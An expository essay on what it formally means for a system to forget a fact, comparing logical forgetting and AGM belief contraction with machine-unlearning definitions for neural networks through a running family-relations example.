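# What It Would Formally Mean for a Learned System to Have Forgotten a Fact

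## Facts in a knowledge base and facts in a trained network

Forgetting, in computer science, is the deliberate removal of a piece of information from a system. Two fields study it, with little contact between them. Logicians trace it to George Boole, who in 1854 showed how to eliminate a variable from a formula. Their work now belongs to knowledge representation, the branch of artificial intelligence that writes information as sentences and derives conclusions from them mechanically. In machine learning the usual term is "unlearning", which Cao and Yang coined in 2015. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) traces most of the early work on unlearning to European data protection law, which lets people demand that a company delete their personal data.

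Eiter and Kern-Isberner's *A Brief Survey on Forgetting from a Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Perspective* describes forgetting in the everyday sense as dropping information from memory so that it is "no longer present or reproducible". These are distinct conditions, because a system may fail to produce information it contains when asked, or may infer information it does not contain. Logic makes both conditions exact for a set of sentences. For a neural network there are several competing definitions, and whether the network counts as having forgotten a fact can depend on which one is used.

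### A knowledge base and what follows from it

A knowledge base is a set of sentences in a formal language that a system treats as true. The language's vocabulary, or signature, consists of the names and relation words for its subject, not logical words such as "and", "not" and "if". We will use one small example, about three people, throughout.

- p: Mira is Otto's mother.
- q: Otto is Lena's father.
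- r: Mira is Lena's grandmother.

The knowledge base contains p, q and the general rule that, for any x, y and z, if x is y's mother and y is z's father, then x is z's grandmother. It does not contain r, the fact that the system is to forget (the target fact). But with Mira, Otto and Lena as x, y and z, the rule becomes "if p and q, then r", which together with p and q yields r.

Logicians say that a sentence follows from a knowledge base if it is true in every world in which the whole knowledge base is true. A world is an assignment of true or false to all atomic sentences, the simplest sentences that the vocabulary can form. Three relations (mother, father, grandmother) and three names give 27 atomic sentences and so about 134 million worlds, but only the values of p, q and r matter here, and those have eight combinations. The rule excludes the combination in which p and q are true and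 r is false. Adding p and q excludes all the others except the one in which all three are true, so r follows. Removing p leaves three combinations: all three true, only p false, and p and r both false. Since r is false in the last of these, it no longer follows.

Cn(A) is the usual notation for everything that follows from a set of sentences A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) lists three conditions on it: Cn(A) includes A itself, enlarging A never removes a consequence, and taking consequences a second time adds nothing new. The second condition, called monotony, means that if r follows from A, no added sentence can stop it from following. Adding "not r" produces a contradiction, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, including r. Forgetting r therefore requires removing something from A.

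Which beliefs must be removed depends on how the system stores them. A belief set contains everything that logically follows from it, so K = Cn(K). No one draws every consequence of their beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi described a belief set as what someone is committed to believing, which is more than they actually believe. A belief set also includes trivial consequences. If it contains r, it also contains "Mira is Lena's grandmother or Otto is a dentist". A belief base contains only the explicit sentences, and the rest are derived from them.

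Two different bases can have the same consequences. For example, if the rule derives r from p and q, then {p, q, rule} and {p, q, rule, r} yield the same belief set. Deleting p from the shorter base also removes r from the belief set, but deleting p from the longer base leaves r because it is listed separately. Deleting only r from the longer base doesn't change the belief set, because p, q and the rule still imply r.

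For a knowledge base, "the system knows r" has two exact senses. Either r is one of its explicit sentences, which a reader can check by looking, or r follows from those sentences, which takes a derivation to check. Eiter and Kern-Isberner note that for full predicate logic no algorithm can decide in every case whether a sentence follows, though the question still has a clear meaning. They also warn against confusing two operations that are both called forgetting: removing a word such as "grandmother" from the vocabulary, and giving up the sentence r while keeping the word.

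### What training leaves in the weights

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from arbitrary weights, then repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Triantafillou and colleagues define training as the search for weights that minimise error on a finite dataset. They reserve "learning" for lowering the expected error on the whole range of cases from which the dataset came. For a language model, the examples are texts and the task is to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word.

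The scale makes it hard to say where any one fact ends up. The largest network trained for *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) has 8 billion weights and was trained on 160 billion tokens of text in 365 million passages. Suppose that a handful of these passages state r. Each of them slightly shifts a great many weights, and millions of passages about other things shift the same weights before and after. The network has no entry for r that someone could look up and delete. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point, that deleting information from a trained model is not like deleting data from a database.

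The training data, however, do resemble a database, and the machine-learning definitions start from them. The forget set consists of the training examples whose effect is to be removed, and the retain set consists of all the others. In the running example, the natural forget set is the documents that state r. The retain set still includes any documents that state p and q, so a network trained only on the retain set might still answer correctly about Lena's grandmother. Triantafillou and colleagues note more generally that such a network can get forget-set examples right by generalising from the rest.

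Removing a fact also requires working out which training data belongs in its forget set. In *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, Liu (2024) uses the example of Joe Biden's presidency, which appeared in news reports, books, private messages and Liu's own article. He doubts that anyone could find every occurrence, and he asks whether unlearning Biden would also mean unlearning the colour of Biden's cat.

### Four things that "the network knows r" can mean

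Philosophers disagree about what knowledge is, and so do researchers who apply the word to networks. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) reviews five philosophical definitions and reports a survey of 100 philosophers and computer scientists, who favoured different ones. One definition comes close to a belief set, because it requires the model to also believe whatever follows from the fact and nothing that contradicts it. Most tests of language models check far less. *Beyond Questions* (2026) reports that researchers still lack a consensus on practical definitions, and adopts a behavioural one as one option among several. Four readings of "knowledge" matter for forgetting, and they differ in what a tester needs to have.

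The most common reading is that the network answers correctly. This can be tested from outputs alone, but it doesn't specify which question to ask or how often. Fierro and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin but a reworded version with Hamburg. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives two more precise definitions. A model *encodes* a fact if it gets the fact right more than half the time in at least one of two tasks that reproduce the text where the fact originally appeared. It *knows* the fact if it answers each of four questions correctly more than half the time, with two questions in each direction (for example, "Who is Lena's grandmother?" in one direction and "Whose grandmother is Mira?" in the other).

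Of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95 to 98 per cent, but could not recall 25 to 33 per cent without writing out intermediate reasoning. So even networks that nobody has tried to make forget anything often produce a fact in one suitable context but not in answer to every reasonable question. If a network fails a few questions after an attempt to make it forget a fact, that is weak evidence that the attempt worked.

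A tester with access to the network's internals can instead check whether r is readable from its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. This is done with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from those activations. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines knowledge relative to a method of scoring candidate answers. It pairs each correct answer with each plausible wrong one, such as Mira with Ada, and defines the degree of knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. The score may come from the probabilities that the network assigns to its answers, or from a probe that uses the activations for a question and a candidate answer to estimate whether the answer is right.

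On about 1,700 questions and three models, the probe measured more knowledge than any score based on probabilities, by a relative margin of 40 per cent on average. In 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on other questions, so it had not memorised these answers. Still, the result under this definition depends on both the network and the scoring method, so a better probe could change it.

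"The network knows r" can also mean that documents stating r shaped its weights during training. Triantafillou and colleagues restate a measure by Feldman that makes this precise for a single training example. It is the rate of correct answers on that example among many networks trained with it, minus the rate among many networks trained without it. Computing it requires the training record and the comparison networks. For a passage stating r, the measure can be near zero even when every network in both groups answers correctly, if the rest of the training data is enough to learn the answer.

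Chang and colleagues found that the training passages that state a fact are not always the ones that most influence a model's answer. They measured a passage's influence by training the model on it for one more step and recording how much the probability of the right answer rose. An ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that state the fact, while their own method, which compares the weight changes that different texts would produce, was better at finding influential ones. Many of the influential passages only reinforced what the model had learned about common names or the type of relation. A passage about another family's grandmother might therefore raise the probability of "Mira" more than one that states r. The two kinds of passage overlapped more in larger models.

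Finally, the network may be able to infer r from other facts it retains. This ability is its closest equivalent to Cn. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) treats facts about families as a knowledge base with rules and considers what they jointly imply. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) states that a forgotten fact should not be inferable from what remains. Unlike a knowledge base, a network can retain the premises of an inference and still fail to draw the conclusion.

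### Forgetting and what resembles it

In the running example, r is true in every world that the system allows before forgetting. Afterwards, r is true in some allowed worlds and false in others, so the system does not determine whether r is true. A system that never knew r may be in the same state and differ only in its history. A system that asserts the opposite allows only worlds in which r is false, so it has acquired a new belief. Triantafillou and colleagues make the same distinction between unlearning, which removes information, and model editing, which replaces it, as when an edited model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

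Refusal is a different case, in which the knowledge base stays unchanged and something between it and the questioner withholds the answer. Bogen and colleagues distinguish removal, which concerns the effect of training data on the weights, from suppression, which concerns the model's outputs, and argue that neither guarantees the other. A language model can even feign ignorance when instructed to. Liu observes that this works best for well-known subjects, since a model must have the information to avoid it convincingly.

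Networks also lose old skills by accident when they train on new material, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Nobody chooses which facts are lost this way, but the line between accidental forgetting and deliberate unlearning is not sharp. Liu lists a method from a 2023 unlearning competition that trains the network further on the retain set, in the hope that catastrophic forgetting will remove the rest.

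A knowledge base can leave r open by implying neither r nor its negation, but a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so it always favors some answers over others. This creates a difficulty that has no counterpart in logic. Liu asks what a model should take Biden to be, if not a politician. The model might guess at random or be confidently wrong, and no one knows in advance which a network without the information would do.

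### Absent and inaccessible memories

Psychologists studied a version of this problem long before machine learning researchers did. In *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) asked whether a person who cannot recall a word has lost it or cannot get at it. They read lists of 12, 24 or 48 words to 929 secondary-school pupils in the Toronto area, introducing the words by category ("weapons: bomb, cannon"). Half the pupils then wrote down the words they remembered on blank lines, and the other half did so with the category names in front of them. Both groups had received the same treatment until then, so any difference between them had to arise at recall.

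The category names improved recall on every list, although the difference was not statistically significant for the easiest one. With 48 words from 48 categories, pupils given the names recalled about 35 words, compared with about 16 for pupils without them. Guessing could explain little of this. For one list, Tulving and Pearlstone estimated that lucky associations would account for 0.16 of a word, less than a tenth of the actual advantage. They concluded that failure to recall does not show what is missing from memory.

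In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the distinction to language models. They gave six models definitions, asked for the word, and selected the words that a model failed to produce in 21 attempts. For the English words, supplying the correct first letter raised the success rate by 50 percentage points over a fresh round of attempts without the letter, and supplying a wrong letter lowered the rate. In the clearest case, a model given a definition of "unilateralism" answered "isolationism" all 21 times, but produced "unilateralism" in all 20 samples when told that the word begins with u.

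The effect is better established than its interpretation. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that their controls don't distinguish between two explanations: the letter may help retrieve a stored word, or it may narrow a search among words that fit the definition. The same uncertainty would apply to r. If a network that has supposedly forgotten Lena's grandmother outputs "Mira" when given the hint that the name begins with M, it may have retrieved r, guessed a common name, or derived the name from facts about Otto.

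A definition of forgetting must specify which of these possibilities it excludes. It must also specify what to compare the system with afterwards, which might be the system as it was before, a knowledge base that lacks one belief, or a network that was never trained on the documents.

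## Forgetting as removing a symbol from the vocabulary

The oldest logical account of forgetting removes a fact by removing a symbol needed to state it. Any question that doesn't need that symbol should get the same answer as before. George Boole's 1854 method achieves this in propositional logic, which treats each atomic sentence, such as r, as a single symbol with no parts.

### Boole's operation

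To forget an atomic sentence a in a formula φ, write out φ twice. Replace a with "true" throughout one copy and with "false" throughout the other, then join the two copies with "or" (∨):

forget(φ, a) = φ[a/true] ∨ φ[a/false]

Whenever φ holds, a is either true or false, so at least one of the copies holds too, and neither mentions a.

In the running example, φ is p ∧ q ∧ (p ∧ q → r), where ∧ means "and" and → means "if ... then". The conditional is the general rule applied only to Mira, Otto and Lena. In the copy of φ where r is true, the conditional always holds, so the formula reduces to p ∧ q. In the copy where r is false, the conditional requires that p and q not both be true, which contradicts the rest of the formula. Joining a contradiction to p ∧ q with "or" adds nothing, so the result is p ∧ q, which no longer includes the rule instance or implies r.

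In terms of worlds, forgetting r means that for every world the knowledge base allows, the world that differs from it only in the truth value of r is also allowed. At first, the only allowed combination was the one in which p, q and r are all true. Forgetting r adds the combination in which p and q are true and r is false, which the rule instance had excluded.

Forgetting a symbol differs from deleting the sentences that contain it. Forgetting p in the same formula gives q ∧ r. This keeps r because r follows from the original formula and does not mention p, whereas deleting the sentence p from the base would make r underivable.

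Conclusions reached through the forgotten symbol survive in the same way. Suppose the knowledge base also contains "if Mira is Lena's grandmother, then Mira is over thirty", or r → s. *A Knowledge Level Account of Forgetting* (Delgrande, 2017) gives a procedure for forgetting r. It first writes the knowledge base as a list of "or" statements, here p, q, "not p or not q or r" and "not r or s". It keeps the statements that do not mention r, then merges each statement containing r with each one containing "not r", leaving r out. The two rules merge into "not p or not q or s", or "if p and q, then s". The system can no longer conclude that Mira is Lena's grandmother, but it still concludes that she is over thirty.

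### Facts and relations in predicate logic

Predicate logic breaks r into the relation "grandmother" and the names "Mira" and "Lena", which creates a problem for Boole's substitution. The general rule covers every x, y and z, so it yields r without containing it. A search for "Mira is Lena's grandmother" would find nothing to replace, and r would still follow. Lin and Reiter, whose 1994 paper brought forgetting into artificial intelligence, solved this by rewriting the knowledge base first. As Eiter and Kern-Isberner explain, each occurrence of "x is z's grandmother" becomes a choice between two cases:

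- x is Mira, z is Lena, and Mira is Lena's grandmother; or
- x and z are some other pair, and x is z's grandmother.

The new wording means the same as the old, but it contains r, so Boole's substitution now applies. If r is false, the rule contradicts p and q, and if r is true, the rule holds automatically for Mira and Lena and still applies to every other pair. The result contains p, q and a weaker rule: for any x, y and z, if x is y's mother and y is z's father, then x is z's grandmother, unless x is Mira and z is Lena. Similarly, in Lin and Reiter's own example, forgetting that John is a student turns "everyone is a student" into "everyone other than John is a student".

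This is the smallest possible change to the rule, but it's conspicuous. Someone who reads that the rule holds for every family except one, next to the statements that Mira is Otto's mother and Otto is Lena's father, can guess what was removed. Rewording the knowledge base wouldn't hide the exception. Any set of sentences with the same consequences implies the conclusion for other families but not for this one, so a person who could only ask questions would also find the gap (assuming that different names stand for different people).

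In the logical sense, however, the fact is gone, because the knowledge base allows a world in which r is false. The guess depends on the outside assumption that nobody writes such an exception without a reason. An author who had never believed r, but doubted the rule in this one case, could have written the same sentences. So the exception is evidence about the history of the knowledge base, and it is evidence about Lena's grandmother only through that history.

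Lin and Reiter wanted an agent, such as a robot, to discard facts about earlier states of the world without losing anything that bears on its later actions. *On the Size Complexity and Decidability of First-Order Progression* (2026) still uses their rewriting for this purpose. After each action, the agent adds the action's effects and forgets the previous state. A visible exception does no harm there, but it matters more when forgetting is meant to stop anyone from recovering the fact.

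Lin and Reiter also defined the forgetting of a whole relation. To forget "grandmother", replace the word with a variable R and assert only that some relation R exists that makes the sentences true. Logicians call this second-order quantification, because it ranges over relations instead of individuals. In the example, the result is:

There is a relation R such that p and q hold, and for any x, y and z, if x is y's mother and y is z's father, then R holds between x and z.

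A relation that holds between everything and everything else would satisfy the last part, so that part adds no constraint and only p and q remain. The result contains no telltale exception this time, but the system has also lost every other fact about who is whose grandmother. If the knowledge base had also contained "every grandmother is over thirty", R could hold only where its first member is over thirty, and the result would include "the mother of anyone's father is over thirty".

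Nayak, Chen and Lin (2007) treat an atomic sentence as a relation with no arguments, which makes Boole's operation a special case. Its only possible values are true and false, so asserting that some value makes φ true is the same as joining Boole's two copies of φ with "or".

### What remains in the smaller vocabulary

Delgrande's definition does without substitutions and variables. Take everything that follows from the knowledge base, then keep only the sentences that can be stated in the reduced vocabulary. If σ is the full vocabulary, ρ the part to remove and Γ the knowledge base, then

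F(Γ, ρ) = Cn(Γ) ∩ L(σ∖ρ)

where L(σ∖ρ) is the set of all sentences that use only the remaining symbols. The order of the two steps is essential. Throwing out the sentences that mention p before drawing consequences would lose r, whereas Delgrande's order keeps it.

For propositional logic this agrees with Boole's formula, but Delgrande argues that the formula is only a way to compute the result. He compares it to resolution, a mechanical procedure that correctly checks whether a set of sentences is contradictory but does not define what it means to be contradictory.

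The distinction matters in practice because Boole's formula fails in some other logics. The following example is adapted from one by Eiter and Kern-Isberner about guilt and justice. Suppose the knowledge base contains only the sentence "if the registrar knows whether r, the file is complete", where r is "Mira is Lena's grandmother". Replacing r with either "true" or "false" makes the condition trivially true, since the registrar knows that a logical truth is true and that a contradiction is false. Both copies therefore reduce to "the file is complete", which did not follow from the original sentence, so an operation meant to remove information has added some. Delgrande's definition cannot add information, because it only selects from what already followed.

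Several other properties are almost immediate from the definition:

- Knowledge bases with the same consequences, such as {p, q, rule} and {p, q, rule, r}, give the same result.
- Removing several symbols one at a time, in any order, gives the same result as removing them together.
- The result is unique, whereas giving up a single belief and keeping the vocabulary usually leaves a choice of what else to drop.

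Zhang and Zhou (2010), in *Forgetting Revisited*, had defined an equivalent notion for relations by listing conditions that the result must meet. They call a sentence irrelevant to a symbol if it is equivalent to a sentence that doesn't contain the symbol. For example, "q, and r or not r" is irrelevant to r because it is equivalent to q. Their conditions are that the result follows from the original, that sentences irrelevant to the removed symbols still follow if they did before, that such sentences do not follow if they didn't before, and that the result is itself irrelevant to those symbols. They point out that the third condition is redundant given the first, but it states something a user would want to check. Delgrande proved that the same conditions single out his operation in any logic with an ordinary consequence relation. Zhang and Zhou's version also agrees with Lin and Reiter's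 whenever Lin and Reiter's result can be expressed in ordinary predicate logic, which is not always possible.

Delgrande's definition yields a belief set, which is normally infinite. A *uniform interpolant* is a finite statement in the reduced vocabulary with exactly the same consequences. It is "uniform" because one statement works for every question that the reduced vocabulary can express. In the running example, p ∧ q is a uniform interpolant after the system forgets r. Delgrande insists on separating the two notions because the result of forgetting is always well defined, even in logics where some results have no finite statement.

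The difference affects what a system must physically discard. A sentence without the word "grandmother" belongs to the result exactly when the original knowledge base implies it. A program could therefore keep p, q and the full rule in storage, decline every question that contains "grandmother", and still give the answers the definition requires. Judged by its answers, this program has forgotten the word, but the rule is still in the file. Replacing the stored sentences with a uniform interpolant prevents this, because the new file doesn't contain the symbol.

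A second version of the definition restores the original vocabulary by taking the result of forgetting and adding whatever follows from it in the full language. The word "grandmother" is then available again, but the knowledge base entails nothing about it beyond logical truths such as "r or not r". Someone can now ask whether Mira is Lena's grandmother, which was impossible in the first version, but neither "yes" nor "no" follows. The second version better fits a system that must go on using ordinary English after it has forgotten a fact.

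Neither version can remove r alone, because r is a sentence and not a symbol of predicate logic. A user who wants to get rid of it must choose one of its three parts:

| Symbol removed | What remains of p, q and the rule | What follows about grandmothers |
|---|---|---|
| "grandmother" | p and q | Nothing, for lack of the word |
| "Mira" | Someone is Otto's mother, q, and the rule | Someone is Lena's grandmother |
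| "Lena" | p, Otto is someone's father, and the rule | Mira is someone's grandmother |

Removing a name replaces it with "someone" in every sentence that contains it, with "someone" referring to the same person throughout. Eiter and Kern-Isberner describe this as anonymisation, and as with other anonymised data, the name can sometimes be recovered from what remains. If the knowledge base also recorded that Mira was the mayor of a certain town in 1998, it would still imply that Otto's mother was the mayor of that town in 1998, and anybody with a list of mayors could restore the name. They also consider replacing the name with an invented one. This is easier to implement and loses the same sentences, but the invented name may show that somebody has been forgotten.

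Delgrande considered extending his definition to single facts by keeping all the consequences that do not mention r, but found that this fails. The sentence "there is someone who is identical to Mira and is Lena's grandmother" does not contain r as a unit, so it would survive, and r follows from it. Lin and Reiter's rewriting does apply to this sentence, because it depends on which individuals are involved, not on how the sentence names them. It would even apply to "Mimi is Lena's grandmother" in a knowledge base that identifies Mimi with Mira. Delgrande accepts that such an operation makes sense but classifies it as contraction, which means giving up a belief.

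### Losing r and its negation together

Symbol forgetting discards the negation of a fact along with the fact. In *Compositional Belief Update*, Delgrande, Jin and Pelletier (2008) describe a knowledge base containing the sentence that Alberta is in Canada and an unrelated sentence about two cities. Forgetting the first sentence leaves only the second. The result is the same if the knowledge base starts with the false belief that Alberta is *not* in Canada. In the family example, a system that had learned p, q and "Mira is not Lena's grandmother" would also end up with p ∧ q. It would be more accurate to say that the system has forgotten *whether* Mira is Lena's grandmother than *that* she is.

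The operation can also destroy information when the system never believed the fact. Suppose its knowledge base contains only "Mira or Ada is Lena's grandmother". Boole's formula, applied to r, turns the first copy into "true or Ada is Lena's grandmother". That copy is trivially true, which makes the whole result trivially true, so no information remains. But r did not follow from this knowledge base, so a request to stop believing r would have required no change.

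Lang, Liberatore and Marquis (2003), in *Propositional Independence*, introduced a finer operation that can at least keep a fact apart from its negation. A literal is an atomic sentence or the negation of one. Forgetting the literal r in φ gives

φ[r/true] ∨ (¬r ∧ φ)

where ¬ stands for "not". In terms of worlds, Boole's operation switches the value of r in both directions. Literal forgetting takes only the allowed worlds in which r is true and adds their counterparts in which r is false. If the knowledge base implies "not r", there are no such worlds to start from, and the belief that Mira is not Lena's grandmother survives intact.

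Suppose the system has only the two rules about Mira's age, "if p and q, then r" and "if r, then s", without p and q themselves. Forgetting the atom r leaves only the rule "if p and q, then s". Forgetting the literal r also leaves this rule, but it keeps "if r, then s" as well. After forgetting the literal, the system has no means of establishing that Mira is Lena's grandmother, but it could still rule this out if it learned that Mira is under thirty. Forgetting the literals r and "not r" one after the other is equivalent to forgetting the atom.

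Lang and colleagues developed the distinction for tasks in which the direction of a piece of information matters, such as working out whether an action can make a statement true, make it false, or both. It is also closer to what people usually mean when they want a system to forget a particular fact. But it doesn't preserve the sentence about Mira or Ada. That sentence is true in every world where r is true, and for each of those worlds the operation adds a counterpart in which Ada is not Lena's grandmother.

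### Synonyms and definitions

A fact can also survive forgetting if other words in the vocabulary can express it. Suppose the knowledge base also contains the sentence "x is z's gran if and only if x is z's grandmother". Forgetting "grandmother" leaves "Mira is Lena's gran", along with a version of the general rule that uses "gran". Under Delgrande's definition this is correct, because these sentences followed from the original knowledge base and do not contain the forgotten word, but by any ordinary standard the system still knows the fact.

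Removing "gran" as well would deal with the synonym, but p and q would still imply that Mira is the mother of Lena's father. This uses only the words "mother" and "father", and it is what being Lena's paternal grandmother means. So when the system forgets r and keeps p ∧ q, it loses a conclusion and a rule about a word but keeps all the information about the three people. An English speaker who read the remaining sentences would infer r, and the system could too if the rule were restored.

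To prevent this, the user would have to remove more symbols. Removing only "mother" would leave r, because r is a consequence that does not mention mothers. Removing both "mother" and "grandmother" leaves only the sentence that Otto is Lena's father, but it also removes all information about anybody's mother. The definition determines exactly what is left once someone has chosen the symbols, but it does not help in choosing them. When other words can express a fact, whether the fact is forgotten depends on that choice.

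### Compound sentences

Forgetting a compound sentence, such as "Mira is Otto's mother and Otto is Lena's father", is even harder to define. The system could lose the first claim, the second, or both, or it could keep the information that at least one of them is true. Removing a symbol doesn't settle which of these should happen, because the sentence is not a symbol. The sentence's wording doesn't settle it either, because every compound sentence has countless logical equivalents, and the result should not depend on which one was written down.

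Fang, Wan and colleagues (2018), in *Dependence in Propositional Logic*, propose a generalisation of literal forgetting. They first rewrite the knowledge base as a list of full descriptions of all the worlds it allows, so that differences of wording disappear. The knowledge base is independent of a sentence if replacing every occurrence of that sentence in these descriptions with "true" makes no difference. Forgetting the sentence means replacing the knowledge base with its strongest consequence that is independent of the sentence.

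A knowledge base that implies p, q and r allows one world, described as "p and q and r". Replacing the target "p and q" with "true" in this description leaves r, which is the strongest consequence independent of "p and q". The definition is exact and does not depend on wording, but it makes the system lose both p and q, although giving up either would have been enough to stop "p and q" from following.

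Removing all the symbols in a compound sentence would be much more destructive. In Delgrande's example, hummingbirds arrive in British Columbia when the salmonberry bushes flower. Suppose the climate changes and they start to arrive when the blackcurrants flower instead. If a system forgot every symbol in the old sentence in order to accept the new one, it would also lose what it knew about the size and colouring of hummingbirds, even though it only needed to stop believing one sentence about them.

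Nayak and colleagues, whom Delgrande and colleagues quote, illustrate the difference with the nursery rhyme about the death of Cock Robin. Someone who can no longer support the belief that the cook killed Cock Robin has to decide which of their other beliefs to keep, but someone whose language has no concept of killing cannot ask who killed him.

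## Forgetting as giving up one belief

*On the logic of theory change* (Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, 1985) gave the standard theory of how to choose which other beliefs to keep when giving one up. Logicians call the theory AGM, after its inventors' initials.

AGM represents a system's beliefs as a belief set K, which contains everything that follows from it. *Contraction* takes K and any sentence a, simple or compound, and returns a belief set K ÷ a that uses the same vocabulary but does not contain a.

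### Six conditions on contraction

Gärdenfors proposed six basic conditions, or postulates, for contraction. The last also uses expansion, written K + a = Cn(K ∪ {a}), which adds a sentence *a* to K along with everything that follows from the two together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the six as follows, where Cn(∅) is the set of logical truths and ⊆ means "is contained in".

- Closure: K ÷ a = Cn(K ÷ a). The result is again a belief set.
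- Success: if a ∉ Cn(∅), then a ∉ K ÷ a. The system no longer believes a, unless a is a logical truth, which no belief set can lack.
- Inclusion: K ÷ a ⊆ K. The system gains no new beliefs.
- Vacuity: if a ∉ K, then K ÷ a = K. If the system did not believe a, nothing changes.
- Extensionality: if a and b are logically equivalent, then K ÷ a = K ÷ b. The wording of the request makes no difference.
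- Recovery: K ⊆ (K ÷ a) + a. Adding a again brings back every belief that was lost.

One objection to success is that an agent might refuse to give up some beliefs that are not logical truths. The objection to inclusion is that people usually stop believing something because they have learned something that contradicts it, and this new information arguably belongs in the result. That objection is weak when forgetting is deliberate, because a request to delete r is not evidence that r is false.

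Under the first five postulates, a system asked to give up any belief other than a logical truth could discard everything it believes except the logical truths. Only recovery rules out this crude procedure, which is why logicians have been reluctant to abandon the postulate despite the objections below.

### Choosing what else to give up

Alchourrón and colleagues also described a way to construct contractions. It starts from the *remainders*, which are the subsets of the original beliefs that do not imply a but would imply it if any other original belief were added. A selection function then picks the best remainders, and the system keeps only the beliefs that all the selected remainders share. They called this partial meet contraction, because it takes the intersection, or "meet", of some of the remainders. They proved that an operation on belief sets satisfies the six postulates exactly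 when it is a partial meet contraction.

Booth and Meyer explain in *Belief Change* that the same construction works for belief bases. Suppose the base is {p, q, rule}, where the rule is the instance "if p and q, then r". All three sentences are needed to derive r, so the three remainders are {p, q}, {p, rule} and {q, rule}. Because r was never in the base, the system cannot delete it and has to give up at least one of p, q and the rule.

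If the selection function picks one remainder, the system loses one sentence. If it picks {p, rule} and {q, rule} because neither p nor q is preferred over the other, only the rule is left. If it picks all three remainders, nothing is left. Each of the seven possible selections gives a different result, and all seven are logically legitimate contractions.

Gärdenfors suggested ranking beliefs by how useful they are in inquiry, which he called their *epistemic entrenchment*. A law of nature would normally rank above a single fact because it explains more. By this standard the system should keep the rule about grandmothers and give up p or q. Removing the symbol r instead keeps both facts and loses the rule. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, point out that the theory requires such preferences but offers little guidance on getting them from users, data or experts. They add that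 exact computation is intractable in the worst case.

Hansson introduced another construction, *kernel contraction*, which finds the minimal subsets that imply r and removes at least one sentence from each. The longer base {p, q, rule, r} has two such subsets, {r} and {p, q, rule}, so the system must delete r and at least one of the other three sentences.

The available choices also depend on how the system stores its beliefs. The base {p, q, r} has the same consequences as {p, q, rule}, because p, q and r together imply this instance of the rule. But {p, q, r} has only one remainder for r, which is {p, q}, so there is no choice to make. Two systems that give identical answers can therefore respond differently to the same request, and a tester who sees only their answers can't predict the difference.

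### Which worlds to admit

A belief set contains r itself and infinitely many other consequences, so listing its subsets is impractical. It is easier to work with worlds, which here are combinations of truth values for p, q and r. Before contraction, the system allows only the world in which all three are true. To stop believing r, it must also allow at least one of the four worlds in which r is false. Allowing exactly one of them gives a remainder of the belief set.

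| Combination admitted | What the system still believes | Nearest remainder of the base |
|---|---|---|
| p and q true, r false | p ∧ q | {p, q} |
| p true, q and r false | p ∧ (q ↔ r) | {p, rule} |
| q true, p and r false | q ∧ (p ↔ r) | {q, rule} |
| p, q and r all false | p, q and r are all true or all false | None |

The symbol ↔ means "if and only if". The result in the first row, p ∧ q, is also the result of forgetting the symbol r. In the second row, the system still believes that Mira is Otto's mother, but it no longer believes either that Otto is Lena's father or that he isn't. On that question, it believes only that he is her father if and only if Mira is her grandmother.

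A contraction may admit several combinations at once. Suppose it keeps the rule and treats p and q alike, so it admits the combinations in the second and third rows. The system then believes that at least one of p and q is true, and that r is true exactly when both are. In the same situation, the belief base kept only the rule, because "p or q" was not one of its sentences.

Full meet contraction admits every world in which r is false, which removes far too many beliefs. In the example, only "if r, then p and q" remains. If the system had also believed that Lena lives in Lisbon, it would lose that belief too, because she lives elsewhere in some of the admitted worlds.

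Maxichoice contraction, which admits only one new world, has a less obvious defect. Suppose the system has no opinion on whether Otto is a dentist. In the new world he must either be one or not, so say he is. If the system later learns that r is false, only that world remains, and the system concludes from news about Lena's grandmother that Otto is a dentist. Symbol forgetting avoids this result because it gives every allowed world a counterpart in which r is false, including the worlds where Otto has some other job.

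### The dispute over recovery

We can also use worlds to explain why recovery holds for belief sets. Contraction by r adds only worlds in which r is false. Learning r again removes them, leaving the original worlds, so the system regains all its beliefs. For example, if it contracts to p ∧ (q ↔ r) and then learns r, it can derive q again.

Recovery fails for the belief base. Suppose the system gives up q and keeps {p, rule}. Adding r produces {p, rule, r}, which does not imply q, because Mira might be Lena's grandmother through Lena's mother, in which case Otto is Lena's uncle.

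The two cases differ because the belief set contains the sentence "if r, then q" and the base does not. Any belief set that contains q also contains this weaker sentence, and contraction by r cannot remove it, since it is true in every world where r is false. The leftover conditional can be a problem when the purpose of contraction is to delete information, because telling the system r also restores q.

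Gärdenfors defended recovery in 1982 by arguing that if we give up a belief and then readopt it, we should end up where we began. Garapa, Fermé and Reis (2016), in *Studies on Brutal Contraction and Severe Withdrawal*, quote this argument and list Fuhrmann, Hansson, Levi and Niederée among its critics. The argument fits some cases well. For example, someone who believes there is a dollar in her pocket, stops believing it and then believes it again seems to return to her earlier state.

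Other cases are harder to reconcile with recovery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reader who learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend then reveals that the book is a novel, so the reader stops believing that Cleopatra had any children. Later, a reliable source reports that she had a child. Recovery requires the reader to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter, although the only evidence for either was the novel.

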